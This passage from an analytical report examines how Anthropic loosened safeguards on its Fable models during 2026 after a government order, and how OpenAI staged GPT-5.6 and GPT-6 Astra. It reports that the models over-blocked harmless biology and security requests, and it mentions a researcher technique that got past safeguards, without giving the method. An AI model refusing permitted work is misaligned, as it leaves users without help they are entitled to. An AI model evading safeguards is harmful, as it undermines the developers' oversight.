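- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

The Amazon technique, as Anthropic describes it, would score low on the first two. If Anthropic normally leaves such findings for the next routine update, the order explains why it acted so quickly in June. If it normally trains a new classifier within two weeks, the order made little difference to the patch, though it still caused the suspension.

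In September, Anthropic began allowing Fable 5.1 to identify software vulnerabilities, while still blocking the development of exploits for them. Finding vulnerabilities was most of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do, so Anthropic was openly offering much of the same help less than three months after blocking their technique. This supports its claim that the researchers' finding was minor, and suggests that it added the June classifier more because of the government than because of its own view of the danger. The evidence is not conclusive, because Fable 5.1 is a different model with revised safeguards, which Anthropic had had the summer to test.

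The government order explains the suspension. Anthropic openly disagreed with the order and did only what it considered necessary to comply. The new classifier was partly responsive patching, since a specific bypass that Anthropic had not foreseen led to it. But without the order, the company would probably not have accepted so many extra false positives.

### Whether Anthropic kept its promise to loosen

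Anthropic has announced three rounds of loosening since Fable 5 returned. All the figures are its own.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Stated reduction | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Fable 5 | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Biology safeguards at launch |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code | Previous safeguards on Fable 5 |
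| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks (cybersecurity 60%, biology 40%) | Fable 5.1 |

Reports of the September release also gave the 85% figure for biology, but this was the August improvement, not a new one. In August Anthropic applied the figure to biology-related fallbacks in general, and in September to fallbacks on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The difference matters to researchers because Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to an Opus model. Suppose such questions made up a tenth of all biology fallbacks before the update and all of them still fell back afterwards. An overall fall of 85% would then require a fall of about 94% in the rest, so a patient asking about a blood test would notice a great improvement while a drug developer asking about molecular design would notice none.

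Biology users' blocked questions also now went to the newer Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, so the substitute answers should have improved.

The 60% reduction in September came partly from a more precise classifier and partly from a rule change that let users look for vulnerabilities. The rule change loosened the restrictions, but it doesn't show that the classifier had become better at recognising harmless requests. If Anthropic measured the reduction against the June classifier, some of it may also have just undone June's tightening. For example, if the launch safeguards caused 100 interventions and the June classifier raised this to 130 (invented numbers), a 60% cut would leave 52, which is 48% below the launch level.

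The successive figures are not fully comparable, because the September figure for cybersecurity covers sessions in Claude Code, while the November ones also cover the Claude website and Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office work. Taken at face value, they would mean that by November cybersecurity interventions had fallen to about 16% of their earlier level and biology fallbacks to about 9%. The November figures still give a rough idea of what users were running into. If nearly all blocks concerned cybersecurity or biology, the three percentages imply that about three-quarters of the blocks under Fable 5.1 were for cybersecurity.

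The number of blocks can also fall because users whose requests were blocked have left. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* quotes the founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models, who said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. If security analysts take their work elsewhere, Claude receives fewer requests that trigger the classifier, and interventions per session fall even if the safeguards stay the same. Testing the safeguards on a fixed set of questions would avoid this problem.

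Safety also has to be measured separately, because Anthropic could have reduced blocks either by recognising harmless requests better or by letting more risky ones through. It commissioned tests of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards from two outside organisations, along with automated tests by the security company Gray Swan, and reported no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak. In June it had reported on universal jailbreaks, a different category that may overlap with this one, so outsiders cannot tell from these results whether the safeguards have become stronger or weaker. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as before.

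Independent evidence on false positives is thin. Artificial Analysis recorded a fallback on 8% of tasks, but measured only a single period, and Lee's experience was one expert's account of the launch version. Le Goff, in *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %*, reports that in an independent evaluation of the November model, a request for a plan to make an application more secure triggered a switch to Opus 4.8. Defensive requests can therefore still trigger a block, which is consistent with a 55% reduction because many such cases would remain. A proper check could start by running Lee's tasks on each version and counting how many still fall back.

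Anthropic also loosened its rules on data. At launch it required all Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, and in its statement on the suspension it defended this as an important part of its protection against jailbreaks. In September, three months after that statement, it announced a system in which business customers store the data themselves and automated checks look for misuse. Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with no data retention until the system was available, so it suspended the safeguard for them before the replacement was ready. The system was still in a private trial in November.

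Commercial pressure is the likely reason for the loosening. Axios presented the September release, which combined lower costs, fewer interventions and more privacy, as an attempt to retain customers. The loosening could still have been planned, since Anthropic had announced its intention in June. But Anthropic gave no dates, so customers and competitors could determine the timing, and complaints probably affected which limits it relaxed first.

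The launch limits and their loosening largely followed Anthropic's plan, so they were planned staged deployment. Anthropic had said that the initial limits were too broad, and it kept the dangerous categories blocked while narrowing the other limits in steps.

### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI also released its next two major models in stages, for different reasons. About two weeks after the order against Anthropic, Sam Altman told staff that the government had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners. Officials would be "approving access customer by customer" during this preview, according to The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. The request came out of talks with the national cyber director's office and the White House's science and technology office, so the concern was probably cybersecurity.

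OpenAI had not published the terms, so the account relies on Altman's message and unnamed sources. Without this information, outsiders would have seen OpenAI give a powerful model to a few partners first, and could easily have assumed that it was acting out of its own caution. A staged release therefore does not by itself show that the company chose the stages. The Next Web also pointed out that the arrangement gave OpenAI some political cover, since critics would find it harder to blame the company alone if something went wrong.

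OpenAI tied its limit on GPT-6 Astra to its own Preparedness Framework. On 1 September it said Astra was its first model to reach the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity, and that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. It began a limited release two days later, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI also said it planned to expand access and introduce less restrictive safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

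Like Anthropic, OpenAI had announced a limit and the intention to loosen it. OpenAI defined the risk level before applying it to Astra, which gives outsiders a clearer idea of what triggered the limit. Neither company has named a result that would make it tighten the limits again.
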